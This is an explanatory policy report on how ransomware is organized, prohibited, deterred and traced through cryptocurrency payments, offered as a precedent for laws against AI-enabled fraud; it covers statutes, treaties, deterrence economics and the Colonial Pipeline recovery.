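# Ransomware enforcement as a precedent for regulating AI misuse

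## What is ransomware, and which laws already forbid it?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data, usually by encrypting it, so that an attacker can demand money for the key. The word now also covers extortion in which the attacker locks nothing but copies data and threatens to publish it. Victims include hospitals, schools, manufacturers and private individuals, and those who pay nearly always pay in cryptocurrency.

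Governments outlawed this conduct early, but it has grown anyway. Lawmakers now face a related problem in fraud and manipulation campaigns that use artificial intelligence (AI), and they can learn from the long history of ransomware.

### One attack, step by step

Large ransomware attacks usually involve several criminals, who may know each other only by nickname. A developer runs a ransomware-as-a-service business, leasing out the software and a payment system for a share of each ransom. The criminals who rent the software and carry out the attacks are called affiliates. LockBit was at times the most prolific of these businesses. In *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* (May 2024), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a Russian named Dmitry Khoroshev arranged the design of the code, recruited affiliates and gave them an online dashboard for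 running attacks. It alleged that he also maintained a leak site, a public web page where data stolen from victims who refused to pay was posted. These allegations come from an indictment, and no court had ruled on them when the department published them.

Ransomware affiliates often buy access to a company's network from initial access brokers, who break in and sell the entry to others. Williams's *Acting in Self-Defense* describes dark-web storefronts for such goods that take cryptocurrency and display customer reviews. Other affiliates break in themselves. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022), a study of ransom payments, describes some who scan the entire internet and attack whatever is vulnerable, and others who pick out large corporations that can afford a high ransom. Common routes include emails written to deceive a particular employee and recently disclosed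 flaws in the software that staff use to work remotely.

Once inside, the affiliate collects passwords and moves from machine to machine until he controls enough of the network to do real damage. He finds and disables backups, since victims who can restore their own files have much less reason to pay, and he copies sensitive data. He runs the developer's encryption program last, because that is when the victim notices. The screens then show a ransom note with directions to a chat page, typically on Tor, a network that hides where a website is and who is visiting it.

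Affiliates then negotiate with the victim. They set the price by the victim's size, and Oosthoek and colleagues note that some justify a higher figure with financial documents taken in the same attack. Many victims hire a professional to bargain for them, but a negotiator can betray a client. A court sentenced one negotiator, Angelo Martino of Florida, to prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he sold his clients' bargaining positions to users of a leased ransomware called ALPHV BlackCat.

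A victim that decides to pay buys Bitcoin at an exchange, an ordinary business that swaps conventional money for cryptocurrency, and sends it to an address the attacker supplies. The payments that Oosthoek and colleagues traced tended to start one or two transfers away from well-known exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken. The attacker then passes the coins through a series of services to obscure who owns them before cashing out.

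Martino's case also shows how the criminals divide the money. He and two other cybersecurity professionals, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, became BlackCat affiliates in 2023. They agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom in exchange for the ransomware and the extortion platform, according to the Justice Department, as quoted in The Hacker News (2026). One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. The three men split their 80% equally and laundered it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's account of Goldberg and Martin's sentencing. That works out at roughly $320,000 each and $240,000 for the administrators. LockBit used the same ratio. Khoroshev allegedly took at least $100 million, which is consistent with a fifth of the $500 million or more that the group extracted. The ratio varies between groups, and Williams gives 70% for the affiliate and 30% for the platform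 as typical.

For this money the victim gets a decryption tool and a promise to delete the stolen data. But according to the indictment, when police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found copies of data from victims who had paid.

This division of labour took three decades to develop. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, posted some 20,000 floppy disks that purported to hold information about AIDS. After a set number of restarts, the program on them, now known as the AIDS Trojan, scrambled the computer's file names and told the user to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. Weak encryption and payment by post made this a poor business. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, used strong encryption and accepted Bitcoin. Police disrupted it the following year, but many imitators followed. Oosthoek and colleagues date the first reports of leased ransomware to 2016 and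 its wide adoption to 2019. In their data, 16 leasing operations earned $95.7 million, while 71 groups that worked the older way, sending fixed demands to random victims, earned $5.5 million. Late in 2019 a gang called Maze began to publish the files of victims who would not pay, and others soon copied the method. Blackmail with stolen data was much older, but Maze and its imitators combined it with encryption, so a good backup no longer removed the whole threat.

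### The criminal law

British prosecutors charged Popp with blackmail, an offence that long predates personal computers, but a judge found him unfit to stand trial. Legislatures have since added offences that match the conduct more closely.

In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the government's own edition of the code, shows how it has changed. In 1996 Congress added an extortion clause covering anyone who, with intent to extort, sent a threat to damage a protected computer, a term that includes practically any machine connected to the internet. The clause arguably missed criminals who encrypted first and asked for money afterwards, since they were making a demand and not a threat. It also missed threats to publish files, because these are not threats to damage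 a computer. Congress closed both gaps in 2008 by extending the clause to threats to expose information obtained without authorization, and to demands for money in relation to damage that the attacker caused in order to extort. That was five years before CryptoLocker appeared, and the Act's separate offence of intentionally damaging a computer had covered the encryption all along.

The United Kingdom relies on the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. *Ransomware is illegal*, a National Crime Agency page meant to steer young people away from hacking, places writing or selling ransomware under section 3A of the Act, and carrying out an attack under section 3 or, if the damage is serious enough, section 3ZA. The Crown Prosecution Service's charging guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, allows prosecutors to charge fraud or blackmail instead where the likely sentence is higher.

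The maximum prison terms for each part of an attack are as follows.

| Conduct | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Selling stolen passwords | 1 year; 10 for a repeat offence | 2 years |
| Breaking in for gain or to commit a further crime | 5 years | 5 years |
| Encrypting a victim's systems | 10 years; 20 for a repeat offence; life if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes death | 10 years; 14 for serious damage; life if it endangers human welfare or national security |
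| Demanding the ransom | 5 years; 10 for a repeat offence; 20 under general extortion law | 14 years, as blackmail |
| Writing and leasing the software | Charged as conspiracy and as part in the attacks themselves | 2 years; 10 if made or supplied for use in fraud |

The ten-year American maximum for damage has a low threshold of $5,000 in losses within a year. Goldberg and Martin faced the 20-year term. The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations* reported that each admitted a single count of conspiracy to obstruct commerce by extortion. The British maximum for developers seems oddly low compared with the others, given that a developer may profit from thousands of attacks, but a prosecutor who can tie a developer to particular attacks can also bring charges under provisions other than section 3A.

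Penalties add up quickly when there are many victims. Khoroshev's indictment has 26 counts, with a combined maximum of 185 years in prison if he is arrested and convicted. The eight damage counts carry up to ten years each, the sixteen extortion counts up to five each, and the two conspiracy counts up to 25 in total.

Both countries' laws also apply beyond their borders. The American definition of a protected computer includes machines abroad whose use affects US commerce. In England and Wales, the main offences cover attacks on targets there, wherever the attacker was.

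Two treaties extend the prohibition to other countries. The older is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, which obliges its members to criminalize certain acts and to help one another investigate them. It predates modern ransomware and does not mention it. In the Council of Europe's *Aspects of ransomware covered by the Budapest Convention* (2022), the committee of member states matched each stage of an attack to an existing article. Breaking in is illegal access under Article 2, encrypting files is data interference under Article 4, and making or selling the software is misuse of devices under Article 6. Article 11 covers those who only help. The convention requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, including prison, but does not set the length of sentences. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's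 *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia has never joined. A further protocol would let investigators request subscriber details directly from companies in other member countries. In June it had 48 further signatories but only four parties, one short of the five it needs to take effect.

The newer treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian initiative. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 countries signed when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025 (CADE Project, *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*). The number had reached 96 by 4 December 2026, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch government's treaty register lists Russia, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union among the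 signatories (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*), and its English version shows that India, Indonesia and Norway signed in September 2026 (Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed. Signing binds a country to very little, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, so prosecutors cannot use it yet.

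Governments are already debating whether to expand the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants a new offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also wants to allow advertising, technical support and payment firms to be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Before anyone drafts new offences, the United Kingdom wants proof that the convention is insufficient and that other international agreements leave a genuine gap. Anjum and Abdalla lean towards the UK's position, noting that the convention's wording is neutral about technology, so a crime it covers is still a crime when committed with AI. A new ransomware offence would not meet the UK's conditions, because existing agreements already cover every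 stage of ransomware.

### Four terms

The statutes and treaty articles above, such as the American extortion clause, are *prohibitions*, which forbid a harmful act and provide for the punishment of whoever commits it. An *intermediary duty* instead requires a lawful business, such as an exchange, a bank, a phone company or an AI provider, to check, report, block or compensate. For instance, anti-money-laundering rules require cryptocurrency exchanges to verify their customers' identities. Oosthoek and colleagues describe how police have used the resulting records to obtain personal information about users and disrupt ransomware groups.

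*Attribution* means establishing who is responsible for an act. It comes in degrees, since an investigator may be able to identify only an account, a person, a group or a state. LockBit's administrator used the alias LockBitSupp for years, and the 2024 indictment named Khoroshev as the person behind it. A *technical countermeasure* is a tool or design that makes an attack harder, less profitable or easier to trace, whoever the attacker is. Police investigating LockBit developed a way to decrypt victims' data, which the U.S. Department of Justice estimated might let hundreds of victims restore their systems. It is equally useful to a victim whether the affiliate responsible is unidentified or already in custody.

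This report examines the claim that laws do little to stop ransomware without attribution and technical countermeasures, and that the same will be true of laws against fraud and manipulation campaigns that use AI.

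## Why has ransomware persisted although it is a crime?

Ransomware persists because attacks make money on average and few attackers go to prison for them. Both facts are hard to measure because nobody has a complete count of victims, payments or arrests, and some of the most quoted figures come from what criminals say about themselves.

### How big is the business?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the best-known totals of ransom payments. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year* (2026), it counted about $820 million paid in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million for 2024. Gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024.

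Ransomware payments probably did not fall in 2025, despite headlines such as The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis can count only payments to addresses it has already linked to ransomware, and it keeps finding more of these addresses after each report comes out. Its first estimate for 2025 was slightly higher than its first estimate for 2024, which was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. Earlier revisions were larger. The total for 2021 grew from $602 million to $765.6 million within a year, according to Chainalysis, quoted in Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down*. The figure for 2022 began at $456.8 million and later rose by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Payments do sometimes fall, since the revised 2022 total was still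 about a quarter below the 2021 total, but they recovered the following year.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) uses a different source, the suspicious-transaction reports that banks, exchanges and other financial firms must file. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) lists $1.1 billion in payments and 1,512 incidents for 2023, both records, and $734 million and 1,476 incidents for 2024. Payments fell by a third, while the number of incidents fell by only about 2%. These totals leave out whatever firms failed to notice or report. They can also be too high, because they include attempted payments.

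The two sources are hard to reconcile. FinCEN's American filings for 2023 add up to as much as Chainalysis first counted for the whole world. Either Chainalysis missed many payments or FinCEN included much money that never reached an attacker, and quite possibly both. FinCEN's median payment for 2024 was also much higher, at $155,257 compared with Chainalysis's $12,738, perhaps because small victims who pay small ransoms seldom prompt a bank to file a report.

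Victim counts have a different weakness, since they come mostly from leak sites. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims in the same quarter. Both are quarterly records. But the organizations concerned had confirmed only 247 of the attacks on Comparitech's list. An unconfirmed attack may still be real, since companies have many reasons to keep quiet, but some of the claims are certainly false or out of date. Arete, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that several gangs reposted old victims or copied names from rivals' sites in 2025. The gang DeadLock published most of its victims in a single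 batch in July 2026, and Pogorelec notes that these were apparently older cases.

Leak sites also list a skewed sample of real victims, because gangs post mainly those who have not paid. A victim who pays quickly may never appear. As the SANS Institute's *Are ransomware victims paying less* points out, a rise in posts could therefore mean that more victims are refusing to pay, even if attacks have not increased.

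Police records are also incomplete. FBI agents spent seven months inside the systems of a ransomware gang called Hive, and the FBI's director estimated that only 20% of the gang's victims had reported to law enforcement in that time, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). By contrast, in *The role of law enforcement in remediating ransomware attacks*, a survey by the security vendor Sophos, 97% of victims said they had reported the attack to police or another official body. The Hive figure is a better measure of how many attacks police hear about, because the agents could compare the gang's actual victims with the reports that came in. Sophos relied on companies' accounts of their own conduct and counted reports to any official body. However, Hive was only one gang, and reporting may have improved since.

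Despite these faults, the figures suggest that ransomware still brings in somewhere near a billion dollars a year and that attackers are probably making more attempts. The ransoms are a small part of the damage. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), roughly three times all the ransoms that Chainalysis counted worldwide that year.

### Would better laws or longer sentences help?

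Outdated wording in the law explains little about why ransomware has persisted, because American and British statutes covered it before it became a large business. Do and Selvadurai (2025) argue in *Future Crime* that cybercrime statutes are often tied to particular technologies and that new ones can be out of date by the time they take effect. This may be true of some other offences. Besides the wording, the obvious thing for legislators to change is the penalty.

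The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how penalties work. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time. His expected gain is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the crime brings in, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value he places on each outcome. Raising either p or f makes the crime less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million deters him exactly as much as a 10% chance of losing $100,000.

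This implies that if offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could save money on police and courts by catching very few of them and punishing those few severely. But Becker noted that judges and others with experience of offenders thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity. Early studies of seven American felonies supported this view. In his model, that can be true only if offenders like taking risks.

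Later research supports the judges. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review by a criminologist, concludes that what deters is the certainty of being caught, and that the length of the sentence adds little. He relies on a handful of careful studies:

- In California, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more for a third. Police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people with one such conviction.
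- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Researchers found no deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offenders face much heavier penalties from their eighteenth birthday. Researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age.
- In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the threat of a short but nearly certain spell in jail made many of them pay.

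Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns. Introducing a moderate penalty may deter a great deal, while lengthening an already long sentence does almost nothing. The ban on ransomware may therefore be useful even though ransomware persists, since many more people with the right skills might take it up if it were legal. The research casts doubt on the value of raising maximum sentences. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, also concludes from Nagin's work that even draconian punishment fails to deter people who see only a slim chance of being caught.

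None of these studies concerned ransomware. An affiliate who sets a ransom based on a company's accounts may also weigh a prison sentence more rationally than an armed robber does. But the threat of punishment may be weaker online. Nagin suggests that much of what people fear about arrest is its informal consequences, such as shame in front of family or the loss of a job. An attacker whose victims are all foreign companies may lose little standing at home.

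Punishment for ransomware also comes slowly. The research company NSI (2024) ranks speed second among the factors in deterrence, behind likelihood and ahead of severity, although Nagin considers the evidence on speed thin. Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian who lived in Barcelona, attacked companies throughout 2021 as an affiliate of the Nefilim gang. Spanish police arrested him in June 2024, and in October 2026 an American court sentenced him to 70 months (Greig, 2026, *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea*).

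The prison sentences that ransomware offenders actually receive vary widely. Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian member of the Ryuk gang, received two years and was ordered to repay $1.2 million (Greig, 2026, *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence*). Prosecutors said that he and his co-conspirators had launched more than 2,400 attacks and collected at least $15 million. The developer of the Ransom Cartel software received 16 years in the United States (Antipov, 2026, *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома* [Fled Spain but didn't make it home], in Russian).

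### The attacker's arithmetic

Becker's reasoning can be adapted to a single ransomware attempt. On average, an attacker earns

expected profit = s × q × R − c − p × F

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds, q is the share of successfully attacked victims who pay, and R is the part of the payment that the attacker keeps. The cost of the attempt is c, the chance of punishment for it is p, and F is the penalty in money terms, including the value he places on years in prison.

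In a hypothetical example, one attempt in five succeeds, a quarter of those victims pay, and the attacker keeps $200,000 from each payment. The expected income per attempt is 0.2 × 0.25 × $200,000, or $10,000. Each attempt costs $5,000. The chance of punishment is one in a thousand, and the attacker considers the penalty equivalent to losing $1 million, so punishment adds an average cost of $1,000. His expected profit is $4,000 per attempt.

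| Change to the invented example | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | $4,000 |
| Double the penalty | $3,000 |
| Double the chance of punishment | $3,000 |
| Halve the share of victims who pay | −$1,000 |
| Double the cost of an attempt | −$1,000 |

Doubling the penalty reduces the attacker's expected profit by only a quarter, because the attacker is so unlikely to be punished. To eliminate the profit through punishment alone, a government would have to raise either the penalty or the chance of punishment fivefold. Cutting the share of victims who pay by just a tenth reduces the profit as much as doubling the penalty.

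The formula treats the attacker as indifferent to risk, so the second and third rows of changes have the same result. If Nagin is right about how people behave, doubling the chance of punishment would deter more than the table implies. The risk also accumulates, so an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at these odds has nearly a 10% chance of punishment, though his expected net gain by then is about $400,000.

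Some published models of the ransomware business leave out punishment. In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), profit is total ransoms minus the cost of handling the money and the fixed cost of running the software. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) used average ransoms of about $170,000 to $312,000 and a cost of $4,200 per attack. On those figures, the probability of payment would have had to fall from more than half to between 2.5% and 4.6% to eliminate attackers' profit. Real attackers in 2021 therefore seem to have had a much wider profit margin than the attacker in the invented example above.

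The same study predicted that many attackers would give up well before that point. Halving the payment rate would have cut the value of an attack to between about $22,000 and $43,000, an amount they could earn as software engineers in Europe. This looks optimistic, because the study apparently compares a year's salary with the value of a single attack, and an attacker can carry out many attacks in a year.

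The share of victims who pay has dropped, to perhaps 28% in 2025, but attackers' costs have dropped too. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ published by Chainalysis. Automation and a glut of stolen passwords drove the price down, although the best access to large companies remains expensive. In the invented example, a saving of that size would almost exactly cancel the effect of doubling the penalty. Cheaper attempts also help explain how attacks can multiply while attackers' total income stays flat.

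### Why attackers are rarely caught

The most widely quoted estimate of the chance of arrest comes from the think tank Third Way. In *To Catch a Hacker*, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues counted roughly 900 American arrests for computer crime in 2016. They divided this by the 298,728 complaints the FBI's internet crime centre received that year to get a rate of 0.31%. They then assumed that only about one victim in six reports the crime, which lowered the rate to 0.05%. For comparison, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes.

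Third Way acknowledges that its estimate is rough. The complaints cover many kinds of online crime, while most of the arrests it could find were for hacking. Dividing the arrests by only the 193,700 complaints that it considered serious attempts at a breach still gives less than 0.5%. A bigger problem is that the rate measures arrests per incident, not per offender. A hacker with a thousand victims may generate a thousand complaints and one arrest, so his chance of being arrested at some point in his career is much higher than 0.3%. *Fighting cybercrime* (Dixon, 2019) presents the figure as the chance of successful investigation and prosecution, although Third Way counted only arrests.

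More recent data point in the same direction. In an analysis published by The Hacker News, the security company Orange Cyberdefense collected 418 publicly announced police actions against cybercrime from 2021 to mid-2025. Only 22 were arrests for extortion, a category that includes ransomware. FinCEN received reports of 4,194 ransomware incidents from 2022 to 2024 alone, or about 190 for each of those arrest announcements. This comparison is crude too, because one announcement can cover several people, and the arrests come from all over the world while the incidents come from American filings. Nobody has published a good estimate of p for ransomware, but the available numbers suggest that it is not high.

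Ransomware has persisted partly because police never hear of many attacks. If the Hive figure is typical, four victims in five don't report them. Investigators then never see the ransom note, the payment address or the traces on the victim's machines, any of which might have linked the attack to others by the same person.

When a victim does report, the evidence is usually abroad. Suppose a hospital's records show that the intruder connected from an address in Portugal. The address may belong to a household whose router a criminal service has hijacked to disguise its customers' traffic. The traffic may have come from a server in a second country, which the attacker rented from a reseller whose supplier is in a third. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes such arrangements and notes that each layer can require another legal request to a foreign authority. Some hosting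 companies ignore these requests as part of the service they sell. Others cooperate but have already deleted the records because no law required them to be kept long enough. The pending protocol to the Budapest Convention would shorten part of the process of making these requests.

### Safe havens

Even when investigators fully identify an attacker, they may not be able to arrest him if he lives in a safe haven, a country that neither prosecutes nor extradites criminals who attack victims abroad. Russia is the main example. FinCEN found that a substantial number of the ransomware attacks reported in the second half of 2021 appeared to be linked to actors in Russia.

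Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Many countries have similar rules and put their citizens on trial at home instead, but the case of the REvil gang suggests that Russia does so when it suits the government. In July 2021 REvil attacked hundreds of businesses through the software company Kaseya, and President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act. In January 2022 the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, announced the arrest of 14 alleged members and said it had acted at the Americans' request.

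Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation collapsed. The Russian courts continued with a narrower case about stolen payment cards and malware, which did not cover the ransomware attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025 another court sentenced four more to five years each but released them because they had already spent that time in custody.

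The raids showed that Russian police could find members of a major gang when their superiors wanted them to, which makes it harder to blame the usual lack of arrests on technical difficulty. There is also some evidence of active protection. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) discusses a Russian security officer who went to prison for taking bribes from cybercriminals, and presents the case as the Kremlin defending its own protection racket rather than starting a crackdown. This is only one case, and an ordinary corruption prosecution would look much the same from outside. But states can have practical reasons to protect cybercriminals. According to Europol, groups that mix sabotage with cyberattacks increasingly use criminal networks as proxies, including for ransomware attacks.

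A safe haven such as Russia protects hackers only while they stay there. Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee whom the United States accuses of hacking, travelled to Thailand and now faces up to ten years in an American prison. Arrests of Russian hackers abroad are relatively rare these days (Eckel, *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*), but the United States extradited three Russians in separate cybercrime cases between June and September 2026 (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June*, 2026). When suspects stay at home, American prosecutors can do little more than publish charges and offer rewards, as they did in July for information on alleged Russian ransomware attackers (iTnews, *US unseals charges, offers reward for info on alleged Russian hackers*).

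But safe havens cannot fully explain why ransomware persists, because many attackers live in countries that do prosecute. Orange Cyberdefense identified the nationality of 365 of the offenders in its data. Russians made up 23%, Americans and Chinese 11% each, and Ukrainians 9%, and 17 of the offenders were British. Americans are probably overrepresented, since the United States publicizes its prosecutions more than most countries, and the data cover all cybercrime, not just ransomware. But individual ransomware cases also involve people in countries that prosecute. Stryzhak worked from Barcelona, and Ukrainian police arrested Vardanyan in Kyiv. This autumn Spanish and German police broke up a gang called KillSec and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected of helping to run it, as Pogorelec reported. Goldberg, Martin and Martino, the BlackCat affiliates, carried out attacks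 even though they lived in the United States, where the FBI could reach them without another country's permission.

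## How are ransomware attackers traced and named?

The FBI could reach Goldberg and Martin at home, but first it had to identify them. Attackers hide behind nicknames and rented servers, but they also reuse old accounts, quarrel with one another and make mistakes. Bitcoin also keeps a permanent public record of every payment.

### Four levels of attribution

Each degree of attribution gives investigators and governments different options.

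| What they identify | Example | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A Bitcoin address or server | The address that held most of the ransom from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company | Companies can block it, and police can ask a court for permission to seize what it holds |
| An online persona or group | LockBitSupp | Investigators can link separate attacks, infiltrate the group and offer a reward for a name |
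| A named person | Dmitry Khoroshev | Prosecutors can indict him and seek his extradition, and governments can freeze his assets |
| A sponsoring state | North Korea, for the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 | Governments can protest or impose sanctions on officials and state agencies |

The evidence needed against ransomware attackers depends on what it will be used for. A hospital can block a hostile server without knowing who rents it. To seize cryptocurrency, American police must persuade a judge that it is probably the proceeds of a crime, but they don't have to name the owner. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the crime. Governments that blame another state for an attack seldom have to convince a court, so they can rely on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

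Attackers can also escape some kinds of attribution more easily than others. A new Bitcoin address is free and takes seconds to create, and another server costs little. Abandoning a persona is harder, because affiliates prefer developers with a record of paying them. A legal identity is very hard to replace. When the United States charged Khoroshev in May 2024, it also imposed sanctions on him, as did the United Kingdom and Australia. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024), a study of ransom payments, notes that victims who pay risk sending money to someone under sanctions. Naming an attacker may therefore reduce his income even if nobody can arrest him.

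### Following a payment

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, is a public file that lists every transaction since 2009. Each entry gives the sending and receiving addresses, the amounts and the approximate time, but no names. An address works much like an account number, and whoever has the matching private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins there. One person can have thousands of addresses, so an investigator has to work out which ones belong to the same owner and then connect at least one of them to a name.

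The way Bitcoin transactions work makes attackers easier to trace. If a user wants to spend more than any one of his addresses holds, his software combines coins from several of them in a single transaction. Spending from each address normally requires its private key, so the addresses probably have the same owner.

The other feature is change, which arises because a user cannot spend only part of an earlier payment. A user who received 10 bitcoins in one payment and wants to spend 3 has to send all 10, and his software returns the other 7 to an address he controls. An investigator who recognises this change address can add it to the user's other addresses and keep following the money. The change address has often never appeared on the ledger before, and the amount it receives is often not a round number, because people tend to pay in round numbers.

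The following invented example traces one ransom through five transactions. Amounts are in bitcoins and leave out fees.

| Transaction | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The victim's exchange: 10 | A: 10 |
| 2 | A: 10 | B: 2; C: 8 |
| 3 | C: 8; D: 3.4 | E: 5; F: 6.4 |
| 4 | F: 6.4 | G: 6.4 |
| 5 | G: 6.4; 300 other addresses: 2,143.6 | H: 2,150 |

The attacker supplied address A during the negotiation, and the victim gives it to the police. Transaction 2 splits the money 20 to 80 between addresses B and C. LockBit and BlackCat used the same ratio, so B probably belongs to the developer and C to the affiliate.

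In transaction 3, someone spends the coins at C together with coins at D, an address to which police have already traced another victim's ransom. The same affiliate therefore probably carried out both attacks. Address E receives a round sum and has taken hundreds of payments from other people, so it may belong to someone who sells stolen passwords. Address F is new and receives an odd amount, which suggests that it holds the affiliate's change.

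The change then moves to G, and transaction 5 sends it to H along with coins from 300 other addresses. Exchanges typically do this, giving each customer a separate deposit address and regularly collecting the deposits in a common pool. A tracing company may already have labelled H as an exchange's pool after making a small deposit at that exchange.

At this point the ledger is no longer much use, since the exchange pays all its customers from the same pool, and coins that leave H could be going to anyone. But the exchange knows which customer it assigned G to. Police serve it with a warrant, or send a request through a foreign authority if it is abroad. An exchange that checks its customers' identities can supply a name, a copy of a passport, a linked bank account and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. The customer may be the affiliate, or may have sold the account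 to a stranger or bought the coins from the affiliate, so investigators need further evidence.

To avoid being traced, some attackers use mixers, which pool many users' coins and pay them back in a way that hides whose were whose, and some ask for privacy coins such as Monero, which conceal most of what Bitcoin's ledger reveals. Still, Cable and colleagues found that only 42% of the ransom addresses they studied had sent money to mixers. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in leaked LockBit negotiations from early 2025, some affiliates offered victims about 20% off for paying in Monero, although most payments were still in Bitcoin. The discount suggests that these attackers will accept less money to avoid being traced, though part of it may only reflect the laundering fees they would save.

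Attackers also protect their money by moving it quickly. Oosthoek and colleagues found that groups that leased out ransomware typically emptied the receiving address within minutes or hours. They concluded that police would struggle to intercept the money unless police were already involved when the victim paid.

### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

The best-known recovery of a ransom followed an attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. Affiliates of a gang called DarkSide entered its network through a remote-access account on 29 April 2021, and an employee found the ransom note about a week later, according to Courthouse News. The company shut down the pipeline, and drivers faced fuel shortages. It quickly told the FBI, and on 8 May it paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million.

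Because the ledger is public, outsiders could check the FBI's work. *Did the FBI Hack Bitcoin?*, published by ISACA, a professional association of technology auditors, traced the money independently. Working backwards from the address the FBI had named, it reached DarkSide's payment address in five steps. One step further back was the original payment, which had left the exchange Coinbase at 5:12 p.m. UTC on 8 May.

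The FBI traced Colonial Pipeline's ransom until 27 May, when 63.7 bitcoins arrived at an address for which the FBI had the private key, as The Block's *US official says 'majority' of bitcoin paid by Colonial Pipeline* reported. On 7 June a federal magistrate judge authorized the seizure. The coins were then worth $2.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. The government had recovered 85% of the bitcoins paid but only about 52% of the ransom's original dollar value, because bitcoin's price had dropped.

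The 63.7 bitcoins were probably the affiliate's share. Cable and colleagues found that DarkSide typically let affiliates keep more than 80% of a ransom. ISACA noted that the address held 69.6 bitcoins, but the FBI took only the part it had traced to Colonial.

Nobody has publicly explained how the FBI obtained the key. In an affidavit, an agent wrote only that the bureau possessed it in the Northern District of California. Vice's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins?* suggested that agents might have served a warrant on a company there. This is plausible, but the affidavit is weak evidence for it because the agent described only where the FBI held the key, not where the key came from. Nothing in the public record suggests the FBI broke Bitcoin's cryptography.

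The recovery required only the lowest level of attribution, because agents had to show that the coins came from Colonial but did not have to name the person who controlled the address. But without the key, or the cooperation of a company that held it, the FBI could have done little more than trace the coins.

### What researchers have learned from payments

Tracing companies don't publish the addresses behind their totals, in part because police may still be investigating those addresses. Academic researchers have had to collect addresses themselves.

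Oosthoek and colleagues collected ransom payment addresses from the public through their website, Ransomwhere. Anyone can submit a report by supplying an address, the name of the ransomware and some evidence of the demand, such as a screenshot. The researchers reviewed each report by hand, added addresses from earlier studies and discarded those that had never received money. This left 7,321 addresses, which had received 13,497 payments worth $101 million.

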